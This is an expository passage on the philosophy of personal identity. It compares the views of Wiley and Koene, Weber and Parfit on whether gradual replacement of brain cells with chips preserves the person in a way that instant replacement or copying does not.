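Wiley and Koene compare instant replacement with slow replacement. A surgeon who replaced 10,000 neurons per second would need about 100 days, and one who replaced a million per second would need about a day. They doubt that a slightly faster rate could determine whether the patient survives when the final brain is identical. They conclude that a patient survives either all three procedures or none, and they favour the view that the patient survives all three.

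Wiley and Koene deny that this is a sorites argument, though it looks like one. They reply that everyone agrees a heap differs from a single grain, while people disagree about whether slow replacement and copying have different results. That is a fair reply, but a good reason to think the results differ would defeat their argument.

Weber offers a reason why slow replacement might preserve the person when instant replacement would not. A tree survives when it loses its leaves and grows new ones, but if someone replaced all its cells at once, we would have a new tree. He explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its later ones. In a slow replacement, each new chip joins a brain that is mostly old and helps produce its next state. After a while, the chip counts as one of the old parts. In an instant replacement, the first state of the silicon brain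 comes entirely from new parts.

He illustrates this with an object that has 100 parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If someone replaces *r* parts per unit of time, then once the process is under way, 3*r* parts are new at any moment and (100 − 3*r*) per cent are old. The old share is 97 per cent when *r* is 1, 85 per cent when it is 5, and 70 per cent when it is 10. If someone replaces everything within three units, no new part becomes an old one before the last original part is replaced, and the old share falls to zero.

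So the speed of replacement can affect whether the brain at the end is the same brain. Weber concludes that if our survival depends on keeping the same brain, we could survive gradual replacement but not copying. He assumes that chips can support a mental life, and he doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion. He accepts that his conclusion still implies either a sharp limit or borderline cases, but he says we already have to accept one of these for trees and cars.

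Weber's model doesn't specify how long a chip needs to become an old part. He says it does so by taking an active role in the brain's work. Neurons exchange signals within milliseconds, so a chip might qualify in less than a second, and an operation that lasted an hour could be as safe as one that lasted ten years. But a chip might instead need months, and it is hard to see what could settle the question.

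Parfit describes two operations that differ even less than slow replacement and copying. He imagines that all his brain cells have a fatal defect and a surgeon replaces them with healthy duplicates. In the first operation, the surgeon removes a hundredth of the brain and inserts its replacement, and does this a hundred times. In the second, the surgeon removes all hundred parts before inserting any replacements. Parfit agrees that his brain survives only the first operation, because each new part joins the existing brain only in that one. He compares the brain to a club that can admit a new member only when 49 existing members are present. The club can replace all its members if they leave one at a time, but it ceases to exist if they all resign together.

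But he can't believe that this decides whether the patient lives or dies. Either way, the same new cells end up in the same places, and the person who wakes up has the same memories. He thinks the order could matter only if survival were like a sacred power that one priest had to pass to the next by touch. If he is right, even a good answer from Weber to Wiley and Koene about which brain is which may not give the patient a reason to care.

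A patient who doesn't know which of these philosophers is right still has a reason to choose the slow operation over copying. It preserves everything copying does, and it may also keep the same brain and leave the same animal alive. Weber says he would choose it.

He thinks his assumptions about personal identity and the mind are widely shared, and cites the 2020 PhilPapers Survey of philosophers, run by David Bourget and David Chalmers. But he accepts that philosophers still debate those assumptions.
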